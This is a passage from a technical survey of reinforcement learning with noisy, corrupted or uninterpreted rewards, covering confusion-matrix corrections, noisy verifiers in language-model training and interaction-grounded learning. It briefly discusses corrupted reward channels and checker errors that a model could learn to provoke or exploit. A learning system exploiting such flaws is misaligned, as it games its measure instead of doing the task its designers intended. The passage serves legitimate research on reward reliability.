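The number of calls needed to tell the scripts apart is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap. This ratio is (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 45 with the true reward and (0.69 × 0.31 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.07² = 92 with the proxy, about twice as large. In a standard test (5% significance, 80% power), the line would need about 350 calls per script with the true reward and 720 with the proxy. The correction restores the gap to 10 points but increases the random variation by the same factor, so the line would still need about 720 calls per script.

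The correction also doesn't change which script looks better, because it only shifts and stretches the proxy. It matters when the line has to weigh calm callers against something else. In the first example of a transfer, a person left 90% of callers calm, and subtracting 0.4 for the transfer gave a net value of 0.5. With the raw proxy, the net value would be 0.83 − 0.4 = 0.43, and the line would continue with any caller who had more than a 33% chance of ending the turn calm, when the threshold should be 50%.

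A belief about whether the caller is calm is a poor substitute for the correction here. If 65% of all callers end the turn calm, the probability of calm is 0.89 after a silence and 0.19 after a firing. These are better guesses about one caller than 1.14 and −0.29, but using them as rewards would give the scripts scores of 67% and 63%. The 65% covers both scripts together, so it pulls their scores towards each other.

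### Rewards with more than two levels

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, extended this correction, which came from research on wrongly labelled training data, to reinforcement learning with any finite number of reward levels. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that a true reward Rⱼ appears as Rₖ. If C has an inverse, the corrected rewards are

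R̂ = C⁻¹R,

where R lists the true levels. For the phone line, with frustrated callers first, C has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and the formula gives −0.29 and 1.14 again.

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges to the right values with these rewards, and that the number of samples it needs grows by a factor of at most order 1/det(C)². For the phone line, the determinant is 0.7, so the factor is 1/0.49, which matches the doubling found above. The bound rises quickly with more levels. With three moods and rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the determinant is 0.24 and the factor is about 17.

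A determinant of zero makes correction impossible, because with two levels it means that the detector is silent equally often for both groups. A negative determinant is harmless if the designers know about it, since the formula then reverses the sign of the proxy. (Learning when nobody knows what the feedback means is a separate problem.)

Their experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games, which were standard tests at the time. In CartPole, a learner earns 1 point for each step that it keeps a pole upright, up to 200, and the noise turns some of these points into −1. At a noise rate of 10%, Q-learning scored 170 on the raw rewards and 166 on the corrected ones. At 70%, it scored 57 on the raw rewards and 178 on the corrected ones. Correction probably helps more at the higher rate because a step is then worth −0.4 points on average, so a learner using the raw rewards does best to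 drop the pole at once. At 10% noise, a step is still worth 0.8 points on average, so the learner gains by keeping the pole up. On five Atari games, correction with estimated error rates raised scores by 85% on average at 10% noise and 81% at 30%. It lowered some scores, including Seaquest's at 30% noise, which fell from 409 to 262.

Wang and colleagues estimate C without seeing any true rewards by treating the most common observed reward for each state and action as the true one. This works only if the true reward for a given state and action is always the same. Script A leaves some callers calm and others frustrated, but because the detector reads 69% of them as calm, the method would count every caller as calm and put the detector's error rate at 31%. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) train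 a network to predict the observed rewards, which lets similar situations share data. Their method achieved the best return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 test settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. But it also treats the most likely observed level as the true one, so the phone line's designers would still have to measure the error rates some other way.

### Errors that depend on the action

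So far the detector has been equally accurate for both scripts. Now suppose that script B ends with a yes-or-no question. Callers answer in one word, which makes frustration harder to hear, so the detector catches only 40% of frustrated callers. The proxy for B becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78%.

| | Script A | Script B, frustration as easy to hear | Script B, frustration harder to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
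| Callers who end the turn calm | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Frustrated callers detected | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Proxy | 69% | 62% | 78% |
| Proxy corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 60% | 83% |

Script B now looks better than A, though it isn't, and correcting both scripts with A's error rates makes B's apparent advantage larger. The ranking reverses when the detector catches fewer than 62.5% of B's frustrated callers.

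The designers can correct this if they know B's own error rates, which give a corrected figure of (0.78 − 0.6)/0.3 = 60%. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (2017) studies this case. Each action has a known function that turns its mean reward x into its mean feedback, here 0.2 + 0.7x for A and 0.6 + 0.3x for B, and the functions can be completely different. In privacy applications the functions are known because the designers choose them, for example by having people randomise their answers with a set probability. A follow-up, *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023), lets the functions change over time as long as the learner always knows the current ones. Even with the right functions, the line would need about 1,840 calls per script to tell A from B, because a detector that misses most frustration provides little information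 about it.

The same two cases arise in medical studies. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that if patients' improvement is misclassified at the same rates in the treated and untreated groups, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates studies that detect infections better in one group. When the studies detected 97.5% of infections among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high, which makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. When the two rates were swapped, the estimate was typically 4% too low.

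If the proxy's error rates are the same for every action, the errors slow learning, as long as the proxy is still 1 more often for good outcomes than for bad ones. But error rates that differ between actions can lead the system to prefer a worse action over a better one.

### When any error is possible

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what a learner can do if it has no information about the errors. In their model, the observed reward depends on the true reward in a way that can differ between states. In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading.

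Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every true reward function and every pattern of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. For the phone line, this would be a world in which silence from the detector is a bad sign. A policy therefore acts identically in both worlds, and if it earns a true reward of G over 100 turns in one, it earns 100 − G in the other.

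Suppose the best policy in the original world earns 70 and the worst earns 20. The best policy in the mirror world then earns 80. A policy that earns G in the original world has a regret of 70 − G there and 80 − (100 − G) = G − 20 in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to 50 whatever G is, so at least one of them is 25 or more.

Wang and colleagues avoid this result because they assume random errors with the same rates in every state, which the learner knows or can estimate. Weaker assumptions may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can still do almost as badly as possible when only two states are corrupt, most states are good and it can move freely between states. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 in true reward per step. This holds even for a learner that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward.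 Such a learner eventually settles on one state, and its observations can't rule out that this state is corrupt.

The learner sees each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no second reading to check against the first. Suppose it can also observe a state's reward from other states, and that at most q states distort the readings taken from them. It can then learn the true reward of any state that it observes either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, because most of those readings must be correct. Everitt and colleagues mention occasional careful human evaluations, an expert's actions, and stories about how people ought to behave as sources of such readings.

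For the phone line, a person could ring some callers the next day and ask them all the same questions, whichever script they had heard. Script B may make a caller's voice harder to read during the call, but it should have little effect on their answers a day later. Callers who hide their annoyance out of politeness would still give misleading answers.

### Noisy checkers in language-model training

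The largest body of recent evidence on noisy rewards comes from language models. To train a model on mathematics and programming, developers have it write several answers to each question, and an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. The checker may compare the answer with a key, run tests or ask another model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when these checkers make mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

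The usual training method, GRPO, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the group of answers and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the constant part of the error and leaves the signal multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

where ρ⁺ is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects right ones. J is also the determinant of the confusion matrix, so it would be 0.7 for the tone detector. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of wrong answers, w, then changes in an idealised model of training:

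dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and more noise only slows this down. If J is zero, nothing changes, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The paper's experiments on Python programming showed the same boundary at zero.

Models often tolerate random errors well. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report a peak score on programming tests of 0.89 with both error rates at 5% and 0.87 with both at 30%, using one random seed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction that noise only delays learning, but found that an accuracy gap remained in two small models even with far more computing. The training set-up also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), with the same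 15% noise, the true reward ended at 0.68 when the method limited the size of each update and 0.08 when it did not.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, offer an explanation for the lasting loss. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and noise weakens the reward but not the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the model then settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains. They apply the correction derived above, with one change. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the correction, so they either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. Without the division, the correction multiplies the signal by 1/J. This doesn't change which answers training favours, but it restores the reward's weight relative to the penalty, much as it did for the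 cost of a transfer.

With random errors added at known rates and the division left out, the correction improved accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. The next tests used real reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, and estimated error rates. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points on school mathematics and by 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming.

The results with real reward models are harder to distinguish from chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the version of the correction that the division cancels. By their algebra, it should train a model just as the uncorrected rewards do, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They interpret the fall as a sign that an incomplete correction does harm. A simpler explanation is that two equivalent training runs can differ by almost four points,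 which is larger than two of the four gains in mathematics.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only ρ⁻. It estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second checker, and it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested this correction using the true error rates. In the main test, half of the questions had a wrong answer in the key, taken from a model's own mistakes, and the correction brought no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. It also failed on 600 database questions, 62% of which had errors made by human annotators. Models trained with the correction were 5% to 16% less accurate than models trained on the repaired questions.

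The average error rate misleads here because the errors are not spread evenly over the questions. When the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects the right answer every time, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J is −ρ⁺ for that question. Training then pushes the model towards a mistake it already tends to make, even if J is positive on average. This is the same problem as with script B, and a correction that uses a single pair of error rates cannot fix it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that repairing the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong keys. Errors that a model can learn to provoke are even more dangerous, and neither correction has been tested against them.

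### Estimating error rates from an audit

To measure the error rates, designers need a sample of cases for which they know the truth. They can then correct an average directly with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

θ̂ = (p̄ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here p̄ is the average proxy, q₁ is the share of calm callers for whom the detector does not fire, and q₀ is the share of frustrated callers for whom it fires. For script A, the formula gives (0.69 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula for language models that grade other models.

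Each rate depends on only one group of callers, so the smaller group limits the accuracy. To know J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, the designers need about 200 callers of each kind. If 30% of callers are frustrated, they need to audit about 650 random calls. El Mansouri and colleagues used 747 right and 747 wrong answers, but they made the wrong ones by altering numbers in right ones. Such errors may be easier or harder for a checker to spot than a model's own.

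In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended films and products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the human audit included only three items that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The people labelling the items could also see the judge's verdict, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

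Error rates can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one audit for several systems assumes the judge has the same error rates on all of them. For the phone line, this would mean using script A's error rates for script B. The paper also considers an estimator that starts from each system's own audited average and adjusts it by the difference between the proxy's average over all that system's cases and its average over the audited ones.

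Another option is to audit continuously while the system learns. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) checks each accepted answer with a fixed probability and divides the number of errors found by that probability, which gives an unbiased estimate of how many wrong answers the checker accepted. Suppose the line audits a quarter of the calls on which the detector stayed silent. Of 1,000 calls with script B, 780 are silent and the line audits 195. About 60 of these turn out to be from frustrated callers, which implies 240 among all the silent calls and leaves 540 calm callers. The same procedure gives 630 for script A, so A is ahead again. Both figures are 10% too low because the audit ignores calm callers on whom the detector fired, but this doesn't change which script is ahead. The designers don't have to assume that the detector misses frustration equally often for each script, although the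 audit must still find out how the caller felt.

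## Learning when the meaning of the feedback is unknown

Designers have to know how often a proxy is wrong to correct it, but sometimes they do not even know which reactions are good. Suppose a company opens its phone line in a country whose customs it does not understand. After each turn, some callers click their tongues and others fall silent, and nobody at the company knows which reaction signals calm.

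In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), Xie, Langford and colleagues study what a system can learn in this position. In each round, the learner sees a context x, such as the caller's request, picks one of K actions and receives feedback y. The feedback can be anything a sensor records, and no label marks it as good or bad. It depends on a true reward r, either 1 or 0, that the learner never sees. The learner doesn't know how y depends on r, whereas in partial monitoring, a related problem, it usually knows how the feedback depends on the outcome. One intended use is a smart speaker whose owner has a personal way of showing annoyance. Another is a brain-controlled device, which engineers otherwise have to calibrate with many labelled recordings and often recalibrate later.

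### The gain over a bad policy

The learner fits a policy π together with a reward decoder ψ, which turns feedback into an estimate of the true reward between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues maximise the gain in average decoded reward over a reference policy that is known to do badly, usually one that acts at random. They don't maximise the average alone because a decoder that always outputs 1 would give any policy a perfect score, whereas it shows no gain over the reference policy.

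Let V(π) be the share of rounds in which policy π earns a true reward of 1, and V(π, ψ) its average decoded reward. Let ψ₁ be the decoder's average output when the true reward is 1, and ψ₀ its average output when the true reward is 0. Then

V(π, ψ) = V(π) ψ₁ + (1 − V(π)) ψ₀ = ψ₀ + V(π)(ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The bad policy has the same equation with V(π_bad) in place of V(π). Subtracting it removes ψ₀ and leaves

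V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) Δψ, where Δψ = ψ₁ − ψ₀.

The learner can estimate the left-hand side from its records of contexts, actions and feedback. The right-hand side is the true gain over the bad policy, multiplied by Δψ, which measures how well the decoder separates good outcomes from bad ones. For example, the tone detector in the previous section stayed silent for 90% of calm callers and 20% of frustrated ones, so reading silence as success gives a Δψ of 0.7. If a policy leaves 60% of callers calm and random actions leave 10% calm, their decoded averages are 0.62 and 0.27. The difference of 0.35 is 0.7 times the true gain of 0.5.

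The learner does not need the value of Δψ. If Δψ is positive, the policy with the largest decoded gain also has the largest true gain.

The subtraction works only if ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the same for both policies. Xie and colleagues therefore assume conditional independence, which means that, given the true reward, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action. A calm caller must react the same way whatever they asked for and whatever the line did. The two scripts in the previous section violate this assumption because ψ₀ was higher for script B than for script A, so the ψ₀ terms do not cancel.

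### Reading the signal backwards

The product on the right-hand side is also positive when both factors are negative. A decoder that labels frustration as calm has a negative Δψ, so it shows a gain for any policy that does worse than random.

Suppose the best policy always succeeds, the worst always fails, random actions succeed with probability v, and the decoder separates outcomes by 0.7. The correct reading with the best policy then scores 0.7(1 − v), and the reversed reading with the worst policy scores (0 − v) × (−0.7) = 0.7v.

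| Random actions succeed | Correct reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 50% of the time | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 80% of the time | 0.14 | 0.56 |

At 10%, the learner easily picks the correct reading. At 50%, the two readings tie, and at 80%, the learner settles on the policy that always fails. More data only makes it more confident in that policy.

If the decoder works equally well in both directions, the learner chooses the correct reading of the feedback only when random actions perform closer to the worst policy than to the best. This condition usually holds when the learner must find one right answer among many, but it often fails in services whose users are mostly content whatever the system does. Suppose the best opening script leaves 95% of callers calm, the worst 75%, and a randomly chosen one 88%. The best script is 7 points better than random and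 the worst is 13 points worse, so the learner would adopt the worst script.

No algorithm can tell from the records alone which reactions mean success. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, show this with a mirror-image argument like that of Everitt and colleagues. Two worlds with success and failure swapped produce identical records, but random actions succeed 88% of the time in one and 12% in the other. The designers have to specify whether random actions usually succeed or usually fail. The 2022 method accepts a reference policy that does well or badly, as long as the designers know which. If they know that most callers are content, they can tell the learner to treat the more common reaction as the good one. Reliable verdicts on about twenty random calls would be enough to tell 88% from 12%. If the rate is close to 50%, the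 designers have to find out directly what some of the reactions mean.

### The E2G algorithm

The 2021 paper turns the identity into an algorithm called E2G. In each cycle, the algorithm takes one random action and adds the context, action and feedback to a log. It then searches for the policy and decoder that maximise

average of K ψ(y) π(a | x) − average of ψ(y)

over the log. The first term estimates the decoded reward of π, with the factor K making up for the fact that each action was tried in only about one round in K. The second term is the decoded reward of random actions. The algorithm follows the new policy for a while, then starts the next cycle. These stretches get longer, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of cycles so far.

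At first, however, E2G takes only random actions, because chance patterns in a short log could favour the reversed reading. The length of this stage depends on a margin η, defined by the condition

(V(π*) − V(π_bad)) Δψ ≥ V(π_bad) + η,

where π* is the best policy and Δψ belongs to the best decoder. In the 10% example, η can be as large as 0.63 − 0.10 = 0.53. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the random stage takes 2K²/η² rounds, which is about 700 with ten actions. With a margin of 0.05 it would take 80,000. The condition is stricter than the comparison in the table because it allows for a reversed decoder that separates outcomes perfectly. A task with two possible answers, one of them right, can never meet it, because random guesses are right half the time.

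Over N rounds, the regret is at most of order

K^(1/3) N^(2/3) / Δψ + 2K²/η²,

again without logarithms. Once the random stage is a small part of the total, the learner needs eight times as many rounds to halve the bound on its average loss.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The learner saw an image and guessed the digit. It then saw an image of a one if the guess was right or a zero if it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, the learned policy was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a bandit that saw the reward and 90.6% for a classifier trained on the correct labels. The digits were real, but the researchers invented the feedback rule, and ones and zeros are much easier to tell apart than most human reactions.

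Even so, the training easily settled on the reversed reading. The researchers added a check that swaps the decoder's outputs if it classifies more than half of random guesses as successes. This works because a random guess at a digit is right only 10% of the time. The same check would reverse a correct decoder on the phone line where 88% of callers are calm anyway.

Grouping similar feedback would also have solved this task, because the images fall into two obvious groups and the rarer one marks success. Xie and colleagues prove that grouping does not work in general. Suppose a right guess produces an image of a three and a wrong guess produces an image of any other digit. Random guesses are right one time in ten, so all ten digits appear equally often, just as they would if sevens marked success, and grouping the images cannot show which digit does. A learner that also uses contexts and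 actions can identify it by looking for a policy that makes one digit appear much more often than chance.

Noisy feedback makes the decoder's job harder. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, start from the same independence assumption but use it to choose the decoder. They minimise

I(y; x, a | r̂) − β I(x, a; r̂),

where r̂ is the decoded reward, β is a positive weight, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the decoder is right, the feedback reveals nothing more about the context and action once r̂ is known, so the first term is zero. The second term rules out decoders whose output has nothing to do with the context or action.

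Without noise, this method did about as well as E2G on the digit task (81.6%). When the experimenters replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the feedback with misleading images, it did better than E2G at every level. At 10%, its accuracy was roughly 65% to 74%, depending on the kind of noise, but varied between runs with standard deviations of 10 to 16 points. The method cannot by itself tell a decoder from its reverse, so Hu and colleagues choose between them by assuming that the policy that collected the data usually fails.

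### Feedback that depends on the action

People often react to a system's action as well as to its result. When a computer guesses which number a person has in mind and displays its guess, a recording of the person's brain activity reflects both the number shown and whether the person judges it right or wrong. On a phone line, a yes-or-no question gets a shorter answer than an open one, whatever the caller's mood.

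The 2021 method can fail completely in such cases. In an example from Xie and colleagues (2022), each of ten contexts has one right action out of ten. The feedback is the action's number after a failure and the next number after a success (with 10 followed by 1). The best policy produces all ten numbers equally often, as random actions do, so it shows no gain with any decoder. Always choosing action 1 produces the feedback "1" in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random actions. A decoder that reads "1" as success therefore gives this policy a gain of 0.8, although the policy chooses the right action only 10% of the time.

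The 2022 method drops the requirement that feedback be independent of the action. Given the action and the reward, it must still be independent of the context. The learner treats each action separately and fits two functions for it, a predictor f that estimates the reward from the context and a decoder ψ that estimates it from the feedback. It chooses them to maximise their covariance,

E[f(x) ψ(y)] − E[f(x)] E[ψ(y)] = p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₀)(ψ₁ − ψ₀),

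where p is the share of successes for that action, and the subscripts again mark averages over successes and failures. The equation holds because the context and the feedback are related only through the reward. If neither carries any information about the reward, the covariance is zero.

Reversing f and ψ together leaves the covariance unchanged, so for each action the learner still needs a reference policy whose success rate is known to be above 50% or known to be below it. Learning is also harder for an action that succeeds equally often in every context, because f then has nothing to predict. With |D| records, the loss in reward is at most of order √(K³d/|D|)/Δ, plus the error of an ordinary bandit algorithm that learns from the decoded rewards. Here K is the number of actions, d measures how flexible the functions are, and Δ measures how well the context can separate successes from failures.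 Doubling the number of actions could require eight times as many records to keep the loss at the same level.

Some restriction on the feedback is unavoidable, because if the feedback only repeats the context and the action, the records are the same whatever the rewards are.

The researchers tested the method on real classification datasets with at least three possible answers. The feedback was a pair of numbers, the action and the reward, with no indication of which was which or whether a reward of 1 was good. The table gives the average accuracy.

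| Method | 271 datasets | 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit that sees the reward | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| 2022 method | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Best constant answer | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| 2021 method | 15.7% | 11.9% |

The 2022 method needs large datasets, and the 2021 method did worse than always giving the same answer. In a second test, the learner had to guess which of three numbers a person was imagining. The 2022 method was right 89.1% of the time with 1% noise, 76.6% with 5% and 64.3% with 10%, while the 2021 method stayed at chance. The brain signals came from a simulator based on real scans, so no person responded to the learner's guesses.

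### Inferring the action from the feedback

People also differ in how they react. One caller may click their tongue when content, and another when annoyed. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) treat the person as the context and let the feedback depend on it, but they assume that each person expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever the system did.

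If everyone can have a private code, comparing reactions across people no longer works. Maghakian and colleagues use inverse kinematics instead, a term from robotics for working out which movement led to an observed position. Here it means inferring the action from the context and the feedback. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | x, y) = Σᵣ P(r | x, y) × P(r | x, a) P(a | x) / P(r | x).

The first factor inside the sum is a reward decoder, and the rest is the probability of each action given the reward. Feedback can help identify the action only through the reward, so feedback that makes one action much more likely also reveals something about the reward.

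Suppose the line chooses at random among five actions, only one of which suits a particular caller's request. Before the caller reacts, each action has a probability of 0.2. If this caller clicks their tongue only when content, a click raises the probability of the suitable action to 1. Silence rules that action out and raises each of the other four to 0.25. The next caller may use silence and clicks the other way round, and then silence identifies the suitable action. The calculation works for both callers without anyone knowing their codes. (A caller who rings once provides only one reaction, so in practice the learner has to estimate these probabilities from people with similar features.)

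Maghakian and colleagues turn this into a rule. They assume that random actions earn a reward of 0 more than half the time, and that anyone who knows the person's code can tell the reward exactly from the feedback. When the reward is 0, the probability of an action is then at most P(a | x) divided by a number above one half, so it can't more than double. If it more than doubles, the reward was not 0. In the example, the increase from 0.2 to 1 therefore shows that the reward was not 0, but the increase from 0.2 to 0.25 is too small to show this.

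The rule can also reverse the signal's meaning. If four of the five actions suit the caller, the annoyed reaction identifies the one bad action, and the learner assigns the reward to that action.

### A third state for dissatisfaction

Most people ignore most of what a recommender system shows them, so strong dislike can be as rare as enjoyment, and a learner with only two reward levels cannot tell them apart. Maghakian and colleagues noticed this in data from a live service, where their two-state policy sometimes maximised plainly negative feedback. Clicks do not reliably separate enjoyment from dislike either, and using clicks as the reward promotes clickbait. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

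They solve this by adding a third level, so that r is 1 for satisfied, 0 for indifferent and −1 for dissatisfied. Inverse kinematics finds the rounds where r is not 0. To separate satisfied rounds from dissatisfied ones, the designers have to name a signal that a satisfied person never gives and a dissatisfied person sometimes does, such as pressing "dislike". If α is the share of dissatisfied people who give this signal, the learner assigns −1/α to rounds with the signal and +1 to the other rounds it has detected. With α at 0.2, items that leave people dissatisfied average 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. This is much closer to 0 than the true value of −1, but still below the 0 for items that leave people indifferent.

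The paper gives no regret bound. In its first test, 100 simulated users had a vocabulary of 100 words, half of them good and half bad, and half of the users reversed the meanings. The learner correctly grouped both the users and the words. The second test used real Facebook posts from five American news outlets but simulated the readers' reactions. A bandit rewarded for emoji reactions ended up maximising the dissatisfaction of CBS and CNN readers, and one rewarded for comments did the same to readers of ABC, Fox News and *The New York Times*. The three-state method, which used the "angry" reaction as its negative signal, did well for all five groups.

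The third test used real data from millions of interactions with a Microsoft image recommender, which was Windows Spotlight according to Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction*. The table compares two learned policies with the service's own policy, which used a reward that engineers had built by hand. A value of 1 means no change, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

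| Method | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 1.34 (1.14–1.56) |
| Three states | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 1.03 (0.99–1.05) | 1.07 (0.75–1.27) |

The two-state method increased dislikes by about a third. Microsoft Research presents the three-state method as better than the hand-built reward, but all three of its intervals include 1, so the safer conclusion is that it did about as well. That is still useful because nobody had to tune weights for clicks and likes. In data from another period, the three-state method produced significantly fewer dislikes than a policy rewarded for clicks. The researchers did not know how satisfied users were, so they had to judge the policies by the same kinds of signals the method learned from.

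### Guarantees for personal feedback

The doubling rule is fragile when the learner has only estimated the probabilities. The reward is 0 for an estimate just below the threshold and 1 for an estimate just above it, so a tiny error can change the reward from one to the other. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, make the reward increase gradually around the threshold instead of jumping, and obtain the first regret bounds for personal feedback.

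They return to two reward levels and still assume that the feedback, together with the person's code, reveals the reward exactly. They also define the rarity of success more precisely. For each context, the expected rewards of the K actions must add up to at most M, which is less than K/2, and the best action must have an expected reward of at least θ, which is greater than M/(K − M). With five actions and one that always succeeds, M and θ are both 1. A sharp threshold would then give a reward only if the estimated probability of the action were 1. The ramp rises from 0 at a probability of 0.625 to 1 at a probability of 1, so an estimate of 0.95 gives a reward of 0.87 instead of 0.

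With exact probabilities, the ramp never exceeds the true reward, and for the best action it equals it. It may give other actions too little credit when they succeed, but this cannot make them look better than the best one. The paper's first algorithm explores at random, fits a policy and then keeps to it. The second keeps learning and tries an action less often the worse it looks. The first algorithm's regret over N rounds is at most of order (KN)^(2/3), apart from logarithms and a factor that grows as the conditions come closer to failing. The second has a bound of the same order if its reward predictor learns quickly enough.

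On a harder version of the digit task, a right guess produced the digit after the one in the image and a wrong guess produced the digit before it, so the meaning of the feedback depended on the image. After 60,000 rounds, the first algorithm was right 75.9% of the time and the second 90.3%. With a sharp threshold instead of the ramp, they were right 72.6% and 89.4% of the time. The researchers describe this as a clear margin for the ramp, but they ran each method only four times, and the standard deviations were mostly larger than the differences.

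They also tested the method on conversations, using 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. For each question, a large model generated one good answer and a much smaller model generated four bad ones. The large model was then used to simulate replies from a user who was satisfied with the good answer and unsatisfied with the others. The learner's choices improved steadily using only these replies. However, its decoder was itself a language model, pretrained on text that included many examples of praise and complaint, so the test is weaker evidence that the method can interpret feedback whose meaning is unknown.

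### Feedback after several steps

All of these methods treat each action as a separate problem, but a phone call has many turns and the caller may react only at the end. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a sequence of steps in which the state is visible and only the reward is hidden. The reward comes once, after the last action. Given the person, the final state and the reward, the feedback must not depend on the earlier steps or the last action. A caller who gets the right answer after three reprompts probably reacts differently from one who gets it at once, so the final state would have to include the number of reprompts.

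The algorithm first learns how to reach each possible final state and ignores those it can rarely reach. For each of the others, it takes random final actions and uses inverse kinematics to learn a decoder for that state. It then uses the decoded rewards to learn a policy for the whole sequence.

Some final states need special treatment because every action in them has the same expected reward. If the network is down, for example, no closing message will satisfy the caller. The feedback then doesn't indicate which action was taken, so inverse kinematics cannot show whether every action is good or every action is bad. The designers have to supply the reward as a known constant, such as 0 for a conversation that has broken down. The theory allows only one constant for all such states, so it cannot handle a phone line that has both hopeless calls and calls in which the caller is content whatever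 happens next.

Over N sequences, the regret is at most of order N^(3/4) if the reward predictor learns quickly enough. Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many sequences, compared with eight times as many rounds in the single-step case. The difference is partly because the learner must also learn how to reach the final states.

In a small artificial problem with three steps, the feedback equalled the reward for 70% of users and was reversed for the other 30%. After 40,000 sequences, the policy earned about 0.70, close to the best possible 0.729. In a second test, an assistant asked a clarifying question and then booked a restaurant table or cinema ticket. It eventually made the right booking about 95% of the time.

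The booking data are only partly real, although the paper calls them real. The requests and correct bookings came from two existing dialogue collections with about 3,700 examples in total. A language model wrote the wrong options, the user's answers to the clarifying questions and the final feedback, following instructions to sound satisfied or not satisfied. The decoder started from the same language model, so it did not have to learn the language of the feedback from scratch. Because every dialogue history is a different state, the researchers skipped the step of learning to reach each final state, so the regret bound does not cover this test.

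When users reply in ordinary language, designers can use the meaning of the words. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) hide the reward from the learner but let it use the content of each comment. They show that rich comments can make learning exponentially faster than rewards alone, since a reward of 0 only rules out one answer, while a comment can explain what was wrong with it. The average regret of their algorithm, HELiX, shrinks towards zero. According to Zhang and colleagues (2026), this guarantee assumes a reliable way to verify what the feedback means, which the company with the unfamiliar callers lacks.

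## Deciding when to pay to see the reward

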